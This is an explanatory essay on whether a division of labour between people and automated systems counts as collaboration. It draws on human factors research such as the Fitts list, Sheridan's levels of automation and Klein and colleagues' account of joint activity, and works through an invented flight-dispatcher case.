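# Whether division of labour between humans and automation can count as genuine collaboration

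## The question and the terms it needs

Human-automation collaboration is the usual name for work that people and automated systems do together, in cockpits, control rooms, hospitals and offices. The name covers very different arrangements. Sometimes a person and a machine work on the same problem and each responds to what the other does. Sometimes a manager or designer has divided the work between the person and the machine, or the machine does all of it and a person approves the result. Whether a division of tasks counts as collaboration is a question for human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and for the neighbouring field of cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their machines as single working units. Philosophers have long asked a version of the same question, which is what makes the actions of two agents one joint action.

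An invented case shows how widely the arrangements can differ. A flight dispatcher is the airline employee who plans each flight's route, fuel and backup airports from the ground. Suppose a dispatcher and a planning program must produce the routes for one day's forty flights.

In version A, the dispatcher plans twenty flights, the program plans the other twenty, and the two never interact.

In version B they build each route together. The program proposes a track north of a line of storms. The dispatcher moves it south, knowing that the northern airports are short of gates that evening. The program changes the fuel load and departure time to suit the new track. The dispatcher rejects the departure time, and they continue in this way until the route is settled.

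In version C the program produces all forty routes and the dispatcher signs the plan.

The three plans could be identical at every waypoint, so any difference between the versions lies in how the work was done. The ordinary words for describing that are imprecise.

### Allocation, coordination, cooperation, collaboration

Function allocation is deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) treats it as a design decision, which someone usually makes before the work begins. They may use an aid such as the Fitts list of 1951, which compares what people do well with what machines do well. All three versions of the dispatcher case contain an allocation. Version A divides the list down the middle, and version C gives all the planning to one side. Version B is peculiar because it gives the same function to both parties.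 An allocation exists wherever there are tasks and somebody to do them, so finding one does not show whether the parties work together.

Coordination means fitting the parties' actions together by settling who goes first, who waits and who may use what. Palanque's 2025 position paper, *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, uses a shared text editor to distinguish coordination from production and communication. Typing text into the document is production, talking while typing is communication, and settling who may work on the document, and in what order, is coordination.

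Two agents can act on the same thing at the same moment without coordinating. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's final report on a Georgia Tech project for NASA (2006 to 2010), retells the 1994 crash at Nagoya. The first officer was pushing on the control column to continue the approach while the autopilot, in go-around mode, was using thrust and the horizontal stabiliser to climb away. He did not understand the resistance he felt in the column, and the autopilot had no way to register what he intended by pushing.

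Version A has no coordination once someone has split the list. That does no harm if the halves are independent, but if one of the dispatcher's flights and one of the program's flights need the same aircraft, nobody finds out until both plans are finished. Version C has one hand-over, because the dispatcher cannot sign until the program is done. Version B needs coordination at every step. But coordination is weaker than working together. Drivers at a junction coordinate by the traffic light even though they are making separate journeys.

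Many writers do not distinguish the remaining two terms, cooperation and collaboration. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, offers "Laws of Collaboration" as part of a guide to "human-computer cooperation" without separating the terms, though elsewhere Woods does not call work cooperation when one party does all of it. Palanque uses "collaboration" even more loosely, listing seven types between human and system. Near one end of the scale, the system is a tool that the user controls. In the middle, each can delegate tasks to the other. At the far end, generative AI could produce an endless supply of images that no user will ever see. Because the scale covers both version B and version C, it cannot help determine whether they differ in kind.

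### Roschelle and Teasley's distinction

Research on learning distinguishes the terms more sharply. In *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, Roschelle and Teasley (1995) call work cooperative when the participants divide the labour and each is responsible for a portion of the problem. They reserve "collaboration" for the participants' mutual engagement in a coordinated effort to solve the problem together. They define it in full as a coordinated, synchronous activity that results from "a continued attempt to construct and maintain a shared conception of a problem". This shared conception, which they call the Joint Problem Space, consists of the goals, a description of the current state of the problem, an awareness of the available moves, and the associations that link these elements.

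Roschelle and Teasley worked this out by studying two fifteen-year-olds, Gary and Sam, who had no formal training in physics. The boys used a simulation in which one window showed a moving ball and another showed a particle with two arrows, one for velocity and one for acceleration. They had to set the arrows so that the particle moved like the ball. The transcript covers about eight minutes, in which the ball went up, slowed and fell back.

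The boys soon agreed on which way the arrows should point, but then began working separately. Sam, who had the mouse, tried one arrow length after another, while Gary looked for a principle that would tell initial speed from acceleration. They talked more to themselves than to each other, and in the end Gary was playing with the microphone. They started working together again when Gary asked whether the particle was going up too slow or too fast. Sam answered that it was too slow, and Gary concluded that they should raise the initial speed. Sam was already lengthening the right arrow. Together they had worked out a rule about what the arrow's length does, and Roschelle and Teasley could not tell which of the two had thought of it.

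The distinction still allows collaborators to divide labour. Roschelle and Teasley count the work in the transcript as a successful collaboration, although it included both solo work and division of labour. Partners withdraw for a while to work on ideas too unformed to share, then bring them back. One partner may handle the mouse while the other states the intentions behind the moves, so that either can object. Sam performed nearly all the computer operations in those eight minutes, yet on their reading the two boys shared control of the activity. Counting who did what is therefore a poor test of collaboration. Sitting side by side is not enough either, since Roschelle and Teasley conclude that collaboration takes a conscious, continued effort.

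The evidence for the distinction comes from one pair of boys, whom the researchers chose as among the most collaborative they had studied, and they offer their definition as one that suits their purposes. The study shows in detail one thing "collaboration" can mean, but it doesn't prove that the word must mean this. The requirement that the work be synchronous is also looser than it looks, because the researchers studied only face-to-face sessions and say they do not rule out collaboration between people working at different times.

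A larger obstacle to applying the definition to the dispatcher is that doing so treats the program as a collaborator, and the simulation was not a party to Gary and Sam's collaboration. Roschelle and Teasley describe the computer as a resource that mediated between the boys. The display gave them something to point at when they lacked the words, and they settled disagreements by running the simulation.

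With that warning, version A is cooperation in their sense if the program can count as a participant, since each side keeps to its own portion. Version B has the outward form of mutual engagement, but the definition also requires a shared conception of the problem, and exchanging proposals does not by itself establish that the program has any conception to share. Version C fits neither term well, because the planning is not divided, unless signing counts as a portion of it, and there is no mutual engagement while the planning goes on.

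### Taskwork and teamwork

Research on teams draws a finer distinction, between taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is doing the task itself, which for the dispatcher and the program means working out routes. Teamwork is what the parties do to coordinate, such as requesting, approving, reporting and warning. Johnson contrasts agents that work independently on taskwork only with agents that work together on both taskwork and teamwork. Version A fits the first description. Version B fits the second, because a good part of the effort goes into proposals, objections and replies rather than the routes themselves.

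According to *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), distributing taskwork creates additional teamwork, because somebody has to coordinate the agents who received it. Johnson adds that this extra teamwork falls on the human especially when the automation has most of the taskwork. In a highly automated cockpit, for instance, the pilots no longer steer the aircraft along its path, but they must put air traffic control's instructions into a form the flight computer accepts and watch what it does with them.

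In these terms, the dispatcher in version C has no taskwork but still does teamwork, because approving routes is teamwork. The amount depends on how carefully the dispatcher reviews the routes before signing. A dispatcher who checks each route against the weather, queries the odd ones and sends three back does much more teamwork than one who signs without reading, but the description of version C fits both.

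### Joint cognitive systems

Cognitive systems engineering studies the joint cognitive system, which is the people and machines that do some piece of cognitive work, taken as one unit. The term might seem to settle whether they collaborate. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the idea, have defined it in more than one way. Hollnagel defines it as two or more systems "considered together", at least one of which is a cognitive system. A cognitive system is one that can control what it does and so perform in an orderly manner. People, organisations and some machines qualify. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, reports that Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book defines a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system together with other cognitive systems, or with objects or rules that it uses in the work.

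Versions B and C both easily meet these definitions. Version C does so even if a reader sees the program as a mere artefact, because the dispatcher is a cognitive system and the program is an object used in the work. Under the wording Sanderson reports, a dispatcher with a paper chart would also qualify.

Neither definition mentions interaction, so version A may still fit, although it looks like a harder case because its two parties never interact. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's two books, Bade (2008) notes that they characterise a joint cognitive system by co-agency *rather than* interaction. In version A, the dispatcher and the program jointly deliver a plan. A critic could still object that nothing controls the pair as a whole, but the split of the list does so in a crude way, by ensuring that every flight gets exactly one route.

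All three versions are therefore joint cognitive systems, so the term does not distinguish them. Hollnagel explains that the field puts the performance of the whole ahead of the interaction between the parts, and defines a joint system by what it does rather than how it is built. That is a sensible starting point for someone who has to find out why a control room performs badly. But collaboration concerns what passes between the parts, which the definition deliberately leaves out. The word "joint" reflects where the analyst chose to draw the system's boundary.

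### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about the dispatcher comes from treating three separate questions as one: what collaboration requires beyond a split of tasks, whether a machine can take part in it, and whether it gives better results than handing the work over.

Replacing the program with a second human dispatcher helps to separate the first two. In version A, two colleagues now halve a list and never speak. Anyone who doubted that A was collaboration will still doubt it, because the doubt was about what collaboration requires, not about machines. In version B, two colleagues argue over each route. If a doubt about B disappears after this change, it was about whether a program can be a party to collaboration. In version C, a junior plans everything and a senior signs, as happens in many offices, and people may well disagree about whether that is collaboration even when no computer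 is involved.

Writers on automation often take a position on whether machines can collaborate without defending it. Johnson applies a standard definition of a team, two or more individuals who work together interdependently towards a common goal, to people and automation because automation can now support judgement, decision making and communication. This may be right, but the definition came from research on human teams. Johnson also grants that automation has no sense of responsibility and no motivation to meet its obligations, and the definition was not written to settle whether collaboration requires these. Palanque likewise holds that collaborative work can be described in the same way whether a participant is a person or a piece of software, which may be true for a designer listing the tools that each participant needs.

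The question about results is independent of both. Version C might give the airline cheaper and safer routes than version B, which would be a good reason to adopt it but not to call it collaboration. Version B might be collaboration by any definition and still waste the dispatcher's morning, because proposals and counter-proposals take up time that goes to routes in version A. Roschelle and Teasley remarked in 1995 that most studies of children's collaboration had looked at its outcome, and that little was known about how it proceeded. They called Gary and Sam's work successful partly because the boys had matched the ball's motion, but also because what they had worked out together lasted into later problems and both could explain it afterwards.

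## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Function allocation became a research subject with a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote for the US National Research Council. They considered what people and machines should each do in the control system of the future, and compared the two in eleven statements. People, they wrote, appear to surpass the machines of the day at detecting very faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appear to be better at responding quickly to control signals, repeating routine tasks, reasoning deductively and doing many different things at once. The statements are known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

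The list suggests giving each function to whichever party performs it better. A designer who follows this rule breaks the system's work into functions and compares how well the person and the machine would perform each one. In the dispatcher's office, the program would calculate fuel, and the dispatcher would guess which airports will run short of gates. Later versions of the method consider more than performance. Usability BoK's *Function Allocation*, an entry in an online reference for usability practitioners, adds fatigue, cost, hazards, ethical issues and whether people want to do the job themselves. It also allows a function to be assigned to a mix of person and technology.

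The comparison is hard to carry out. Price, reviewing allocation methods in 1985, pointed out that they need large quantities of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design, and he doubted that anyone would ever have such data. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think he has been proved right. Even so, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, report that a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

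### Jordan's reply

In a 1963 article on allocation, Jordan accepted the facts in the list but rejected how engineers used them. To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe what the person does in terms that also fit the machine. But once the work is described that exactly, an engineer can build a machine to do it, probably better. "To the extent that man becomes comparable to a machine", Jordan wrote, we no longer need him. A designer who kept comparing the two would eventually design people out of the system.

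Jordan held that people and machines are complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible. De Winter and Dodou observe that this contrast is a reduced form of the Fitts list, and they have a point, since Jordan did not dispute the facts. The Fitts rule uses the contrast to assign each task to either a person or a machine, whereas the complementary view treats it as a reason to keep both on the task.

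Fitts had seen the paradox by 1962, when he wrote that if nobody can build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows how little psychologists understand the function. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list never assumed a mechanical description of everything people do, because Fitts and his colleagues wrote in 1951 that no one had managed to build a machine that reasons inductively. That answer was already weaker by 2011, when de Winter and Dodou themselves counted machine learning as inductive reasoning by computers. Jordan's claim is conditional, and it covers more functions each time engineers automate one that the list assigned to people.

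### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described the arrangements in between. They were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, at a time when engineers could not build a robot to do such work alone but could give the operator some help from a computer. Their ten levels, in the shortened form that most later writers use, are these:

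| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, and then always informs the person |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
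| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and does everything |

The original table ran to three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains that it had one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. (This is Matthew Johnson, not the Johnson of the NASA report.) The shortened list describes only the computer, so most discussions leave out the part of the table that showed how the person and the computer interacted.

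Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the scale in 2000 by distinguishing four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can then have a different level of automation for each type. A route-planning program might collect weather reports without telling anyone, rank the possible tracks, leave the choice of track to the dispatcher, and file the finished plan automatically. Other designers let the allocation change during the work, for instance by moving tasks to the machine when the operator has too much to do. In 1994, Rouse asked why a function should be assigned only to the person or only to the machine when either could do it acceptably.

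### The substitution myth

All these methods move tasks from one party to another. In 1997 Sarter, Woods and Billings gave the name "substitution myth" to the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue against function allocation. They say that counting who does what is quantitative, while the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that can be listed. They wanted developers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

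*The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells a study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams who had received new technology for monitoring patients during heart bypass surgery. The teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only if they reconfigured the display first. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors and called up a window with a fixed scale. They did this so regularly that staff began to call the result the "normal" screen. No allocation of tasks made in advance would have included this job, because the job did not exist until the equipment arrived.

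De Winter and Dodou reject the charge that the list treats machines as simple replacements for people, arguing that distinctively human abilities are one of its main themes. But this answers a different complaint, since a designer could take account of every human strength on the list and still fail to foresee the extra work in the operating theatre.

But Dekker and Woods go too far when they tell developers to abandon the question of who does what. Someone must still decide whether the dispatcher or the program calculates the fuel. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern's objection that anyone who wants to work with engineers must keep a concrete interest in allocation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, also calls the allocation of roles critical to system design, but admits that the field has made little progress on it in sixty years. Designers still need an allocation,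 even though the operating-theatre case shows that it is an incomplete design.

### Six problems with levels

Johnson and colleagues criticise the ten levels, which they call levels of autonomy, on six grounds.

Johnson and colleagues begin by noting that the scale mixes different kinds of function. At level 1 the person finds the options, selects one and starts the action, all of which is taskwork. Approving a suggestion at level 5 and informing the person at level 7 are teamwork. Moving up the scale therefore changes the kind of work involved, not only how much of it is handed over. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed four types that separate some of these functions, but Johnson and colleagues object that the types still leave out how the functions depend on each other.

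The levels do not form a reliable order either. A computer that only offers options ranks below one that selects an action, but it may have more influence over the result if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. The rating also depends on what counts as part of the task. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition run by a US defence research agency, were meant to drive a set course with full autonomy, but might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous in the contest but would have been fully autonomous on an empty road.

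The next problem is that autonomy depends on the context of the activity. Sheridan and Verplank's title restricted their table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The original table also assumed that only the person could request options and only the computer could report. This made the person a supervisor who starts the activity and has an implied duty to monitor it. The table could not describe a program that noticed a storm and asked the dispatcher for options.

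Johnson and colleagues also think that levels lead people to oversimplify, above all by treating simultaneous activity as a sequence. Their example is level 6, where the computer has to inform the person in plenty of time to stop it. This implies that the person is watching while the computer works and can intervene, but the table contains no function for stopping.

Their fifth objection concerns future machines that would work as members of a team. Such machines need to be predictable, open about what they are doing, and easy for a partner to redirect, and making a machine more independent does not give it any of these qualities. A good teammate also offers help that the others could manage without, such as mentioning that it has started to rain. A machine's level of independence does not show whether it can do this.

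Finally, the levels give designers little guidance. Suppose a designer lets the computer select an option as soon as it has found the options, without waiting for the person to ask. This counts as a step up the scale, but the designer has to build and try both this system and another to learn whether it is an improvement. Johnson and colleagues argue that analysing who depends on whom would predict two losses beforehand. The person could no longer direct the automation by choosing when it makes a selection, and would no longer see the options.

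The lack of guidance is the most serious of these objections and the hardest to fix, because a single number cannot describe what each party needs from the other. The complaint about context applies mainly to researchers who used the table for more than its title covers, and adding one entry would supply the missing stop function.

As an alternative to the Fitts list, Johnson and colleagues point to the "Un-Fitts List", which Hoffman, Woods and others put forward in 2002. It is meant to show how people and machines can add to each other's competence and make up for each other's limitations, instead of simply dividing the work. Johnson and colleagues turned it into a form for designers, with columns for what the person does, what the computer does, and what each depends on the other for. In version A of the dispatcher case, the two dependence columns would be blank. In version B, they would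 show that the dispatcher depends on the program for a new fuel figure whenever the track moves, and that the program depends on the dispatcher for news of the gate shortage.

### What defenders say

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory rather than a design method. They say it explains and predicts how designers divide work, and they judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for models: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They admit that the list leaves out motivation, learning, cost, organisational context and much else. They reply that every model leaves things out, and that the more detailed allocation models tend to cover only one kind of decision or to have been tested only in a laboratory. The list captures what they consider the most important regularity of automation,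 that machines are given the functions they perform better than people. In the systems they considered, machines usually gathered data and handled routine control while operators diagnosed problems and planned.

In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose some of their manual flying skill. They urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when these break down, and they wanted human roles to be active. Several of these worries became famous only after 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described them as "ironies of automation". Fitts and his colleagues also distinguished four degrees of automation, from fully automatic control to human control with good data displays. Sheridan and Verplank proposed their ten levels in 1978.

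Hollnagel and Dekker take a much less generous view of the same report. They quote its remark about "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine" and argue that the comparison has always used technological standards, which make the variability of human performance look like a defect. In their view, systems work because people vary what they do, and so make up for what designers failed to imagine. The report also gives some support to De Winter and Dodou's more generous reading, because its foreword includes a warning against relying exclusively on the "machine" model of human behaviour.

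Fitts later called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". That seems too harsh if the list is a rough theory of what designers automate. But such a theory can be accurate without explaining how people and machines should work together afterwards, and it has to be revised as machines improve. In version C the program has taken over the planning, which de Winter and Dodou still assigned to people. They fairly reply to their critics that theories of complementarity give no guidance on whether to automate a given function and are hard to test. They also cite Sheridan's 2004 comment that the meaning of human-machine cooperation had yet to be worked out in useful terms. Critics who want to replace allocation with teamwork need to explain what the teamwork consists of.

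The levels of automation also have defenders. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they stay aware of the situation and can step in more easily. Kaber has since conceded that results from individual experiments conflict. He still prefers making the levels finer-grained to abandoning them, because he considers them useful and thinks designers have nothing better. He adds that SAE, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, has adopted a set of levels for automated driving.

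In their reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that a model that predicts badly can be useful, and they think the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a failed concept. Their evidence starts with a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 studies, only four of which used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning present the results of those four alongside their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The five studies yield fifteen rank correlations between the degree of automation and outcomes such as performance, workload and situation awareness. Twelve are zero. Two of the other three concern routine performance, and they have opposite signs.

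This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ranking counts a difference only when a study found it statistically significant, and small studies often miss real effects. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Still, the burden of proof is on those who say the levels can be used for prediction, and they have little evidence for complex workplaces.

Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels of automation too. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels and then revised them. Pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off in combinations that do not fit a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The SAE levels have lasted longer,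 but they leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the driving.

### Allocation by negotiation

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, propose allocating tasks partly by how far the members of a mixed team trust one another, with each member continually adjusting that trust. It depends on whether a teammate is able and available to do the job, how likely it is to succeed, and whether it respects the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits. If the others give the best performer of a task a low rating, the team might do better to choose the next best. Members could also negotiate the allocation, which would then be a kind of contract between the member who performs the task and those affected by it.

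Baber and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated maze and four software agents. A red square is a token to the agent that collects tokens but a trap to others, so an agent that reports one may have to explain what the square means to it. Sending a message takes a turn the agent could have spent moving. The agents' trust scores rise and fall as they act, in line with the scheme.

No people took part in the simulation, and the researchers assigned the capability scores from their own assumptions. It therefore shows that one can calculate such a scheme, but not that a human team would work better under it. The simulation is relevant here because negotiation is teamwork, and Baber and colleagues had to add it because allocation does not itself include it. Even with negotiation, the parties might discuss only who does which job, then do the jobs without further contact.

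### The dispatcher's three allocations

The Fitts rule could hardly have produced version A's even split of the flights. It compares the parties function by function, and here both have the same function, so whichever plans routes better should get all forty. A split makes sense only if they are about equally good, and critics of the list have long complained that it ignores this possibility. On the ten-level scale, half the flights are at level 1 and the other half at level 10. These levels determine who is responsible for each flight, but not how the two halves should fit together.

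Version B does not fit a single level of the scale. When the program proposes a track, it is at level 4. When the dispatcher moves the track south and the program recalculates the fuel, the person has made the suggestion and the machine has responded, and the scale has no level for that. A finer allocation could give tracks to the dispatcher, and fuel and departure times to the program. This would correctly describe who decides what, but two parties who never reconsidered anything could follow it exactly. It would not require the dispatcher to object to a departure time, or the program to propose a different time in response.

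Version C is level 5, since the program's plan takes effect only if the dispatcher signs it. The allocation doesn't specify how long the dispatcher has to read the plan, what the program shows besides the routes, or whether a rejected route comes back with changes. The version is level 5 whether the dispatcher reviews the plan carefully or signs without reading it. An airline could make careful review much easier, without reassigning any task, by having the program mark the routes where the forecast is doubtful.

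## Conditions for joint activity in cognitive systems engineering

The critics of function allocation wanted designers to think about teamwork, so they needed to explain what teamwork requires. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), including Woods, gave the fullest account from cognitive systems engineering in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a chapter for a book on simulating organisations. They first looked at relay races, road traffic and the coaching of high-school football teams to work out what people have to do for one another in joint activity. They then asked what a machine would need in order to join in.

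### What the account takes from Clark

Most of the framework comes from Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied conversation. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) argued that talking is a joint action, one that several people carry out by coordinating with each other. He compared it to a piano duet. When Clark plays a Mozart sonata alone, he decides when to begin, how fast to go and when to play loudly. When he plays a duet with his friend Michael, each player's decisions about these things depend on what the other does.

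Suppose Clark plays his part of the duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with Michael. Someone who heard only Clark's part through earphones might not notice any difference. But Clark does something different the second time, because he fits every action to Michael's. The dispatcher's three plans differ in the same way.

Participants in a joint action can have different roles. A driver approaching a crosswalk coordinates with the pedestrian who wants to cross, and a shop assistant putting a shoe on a customer's foot coordinates with the customer, who holds the foot out. Similarly, Gary and Sam could share control of their simulation while Sam held the mouse.

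Klein and colleagues extended this analysis from conversation to teamwork in general, though they warned that a single analogy can mislead. They added their other cases because conversation has no leader whose orders the others follow and rarely needs the split-second timing of a relay team.

### Two criteria

According to Klein and colleagues, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and if their work is interdependent.

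"Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity" describes the intention behind joint activity as an aim to produce a "genuine joint project", different from what any one person could do alone, and introduces it with Woods's remark that it is not cooperation if one party does it all. Taken literally, the demand for a different product is too strict, because the paper's own reasons for working jointly include finishing faster and enjoying the company, and people with those reasons may want exactly what one of them could have produced alone. The paper also lists coercion, as when a boss assigns a group to a task. The criterion therefore has to concern what the parties are trying to do together, and cannot require an unusual result or even that anyone volunteered.

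Interdependence means that what each party does depends in some significant way on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Similarly, army units that set out on related missions on a shared schedule are not engaged in a joint activity if they have no further influence on each other.

The most useful example for the dispatcher is a pair of researchers who agree that one will write the first half of a paper and the other the second, with somebody combining the halves at the end. Klein and colleagues call this parallel activity, not joint activity. The two researchers seem to have the right intention, since they agreed on the plan and want a single paper. But neither one's writing affects the other's. If the first researcher abandons a definition on page three, the second can go on using it on page twelve, and the arrangement gives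 them no way to notice the inconsistency until the halves are combined.

Whether the two researchers' project is joint depends largely on whether they merely assemble their halves. Elsewhere in the chapter, Klein and colleagues describe writing a research article as a joint activity that contains smaller ones, such as creating the outline. If the researchers outline the article together and later rewrite each other's halves, they work jointly at both stages, and only the drafting in between is parallel. A project split fifty-fifty can therefore be joint at several stages or at none, so it makes more sense to apply the criteria to each stage than to the whole project.

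### The Basic Compact and the convoy

People who act jointly also enter into what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to take part in the joint activity and carry out the duties of coordinating it. The members of a relay team enter into it by being on the team, and two people having a furious argument are bound by it for as long as they want the argument to continue.

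The compact commits each party to partly aligning its goals with the others', which typically means giving up a short-term aim for a longer-term one. It also commits them to watching for misunderstandings and repairing them. More specific duties include acknowledging signals, behaving predictably and telling the others before dropping out. The parties have to keep renewing the compact, and it can be weak. Some teams simplify their plans because they know they could not manage complicated interactions.

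Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with a convoy of two cars, a simplified version of an example by Cohen and Levesque (1991). Bob wants to drive home after a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going to a place near his home. Bob could just follow her car, but he would lose her if she drove fast or ran a red light. If Alice has agreed to lead him, she gives up some short-term goals to help him keep up. She slows down, does not weave through traffic, and passes up a shorter route that would be harder to follow.

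Suppose Alice and Bob arrange the convoy through an intermediary, who mentions to Alice that Bob will be following her. Bob is not sure whether she has agreed. On the way he sees her turn down one side street after another, decides she is lost, and leaves. Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob briefly takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows the way and goes home without him.

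In both stories, the duty to tell the other party before leaving goes unmet. This can happen without either driver being careless or selfish. Bob does not warn Alice because he is not sure she is leading him, and Alice does not check on Bob because she is not sure he still needs her. The intermediary told Alice something about Bob's plans, but that did not put either driver under an obligation that both knew about.

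In his later *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, Clark explains why passing on the fact is not enough. He distinguishes telling someone about a plan from making a "participatory commitment", which each person makes on condition that the other does too. If I tell you that I am going for coffee at noon and then stay at home, I may be embarrassed, but if we had agreed to meet, I have wasted your time and spoiled what we were going to do together. Clark holds that a joint commitment is simply the sum of these conditional commitments.

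Making a compact can take only a brief exchange. Clark describes two people, Ann and Burton, whom researchers filmed assembling a television stand. Burton picked up the top piece and suggested that they do that one next, and Ann said "Okay". Both were now committed to the task, and each knew that the other was. Alice and Bob never had an exchange like this. A conscientious intermediary might have arranged a compact for them by carrying answers back and forth until both were sure. Klein and colleagues claim only that a compact is difficult to arrange by proxy.

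### Predicting, understanding and redirecting

People can accept these duties and still be unable to carry them out. According to Klein and colleagues, parties to a joint activity need interpredictability, common ground and directability to coordinate effectively.

Interpredictability is each party's ability to predict what the others will do next, how long a job will take them and how hard they will find it. A person who needs to predict colleagues also has a duty to be predictable to them. Shared routines help by making silence informative. If the routine is to call out on seeing a hazard, a colleague who has not called has probably not seen one.

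Common ground makes much of this prediction possible. Klein and colleagues cite *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), which used the term for people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. For example, a relay runner coming up behind a teammate only has to say "stick", and the teammate reaches back for the baton. Without common ground, the runner would have to explain the whole handover. Common ground consists of what the parties knew beforehand, including what they knew about each other, what has happened since they started, and the present state of the work, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard.

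Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of testing, updating and repairing what people take each other to understand. This understanding is always eroding, because each party keeps receiving information that the others lack. Common ground does not require everyone to know the same things, and Klein and colleagues think that different points of view may even improve the work, because the parties have to reconcile them.

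One of their examples is a real case involving a flight dispatcher. After a flight had left Dallas/Fort Worth for Miami, the dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms and, with the captain's agreement, changed the route. The first air traffic control centre approved the change, and the dispatcher turned his attention to the roughly thirty other aircraft he was responsible for. The next control centre then put the flight back on its old route. The captain accepted this because he assumed that the controllers knew about the storms, but the controllers had incomplete weather information for that area and were concentrating on north-south traffic along the Florida coast. The old route trapped the aircraft south of the storms. It circled until fuel began to run low, and the crew then flew through the weather to land at Miami.

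Klein and colleagues find the same pattern in many breakdowns. One party wrongly believes that another knows something. The other does not know that the information is needed, so does not ask, and the first party takes this silence as a sign that all is well. In the Miami case, each person did his own part of the job competently. The dispatcher could have explained the storms to the second centre, but he thought the matter was closed and did not know that anyone had reopened it.

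Some researchers think common ground is a poor tool for describing such cases. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, examined Clark's theory in the operating room and urged researchers to find ways of describing joint activity without it. One reason for caution is that an observer can see what people say and do, but not whether they understand a situation the same way. Klein and colleagues concede part of this, noting that people can look at the same scene and wrongly believe they interpret it alike. They cite earlier work that Koschmann and LeBaron wrote with Feltovich. The Miami case can be explained without the concept. The captain did not mention the storms and the controllers did not ask the reason for the route, which is enough to explain what went wrong and what would have prevented it.

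Directability is the extent to which one party can redirect another while the work is under way. Klein and colleagues treat it as central to interdependence. The two are hard to separate, because if neither party can change how the other works, their actions do not depend on each other, even if they sit in the same room.

Joint activity takes effort, and the parties lose time when they wait for each other, hand work over, or carry on in the old direction before hearing about the new one. A 400-metre relay team usually has four runners. A team of 24 would have fresher runners, but it would lose more time in the hand-overs than it gained. A manager may therefore have good reason to prefer two people who work in parallel to two who work jointly.

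### Motorists and co-authors

Klein and colleagues also include motorists on a highway among their cases of joint activity. Motorists are strangers who, they say, in no sense form a team, and who almost certainly share no goal apart from self-protection. Yet on their account, motorists coordinate under a Basic Compact to follow the rules of the road, while the two researchers who want to publish a paper together are merely working in parallel. The motorists may not meet the criteria for joint activity.

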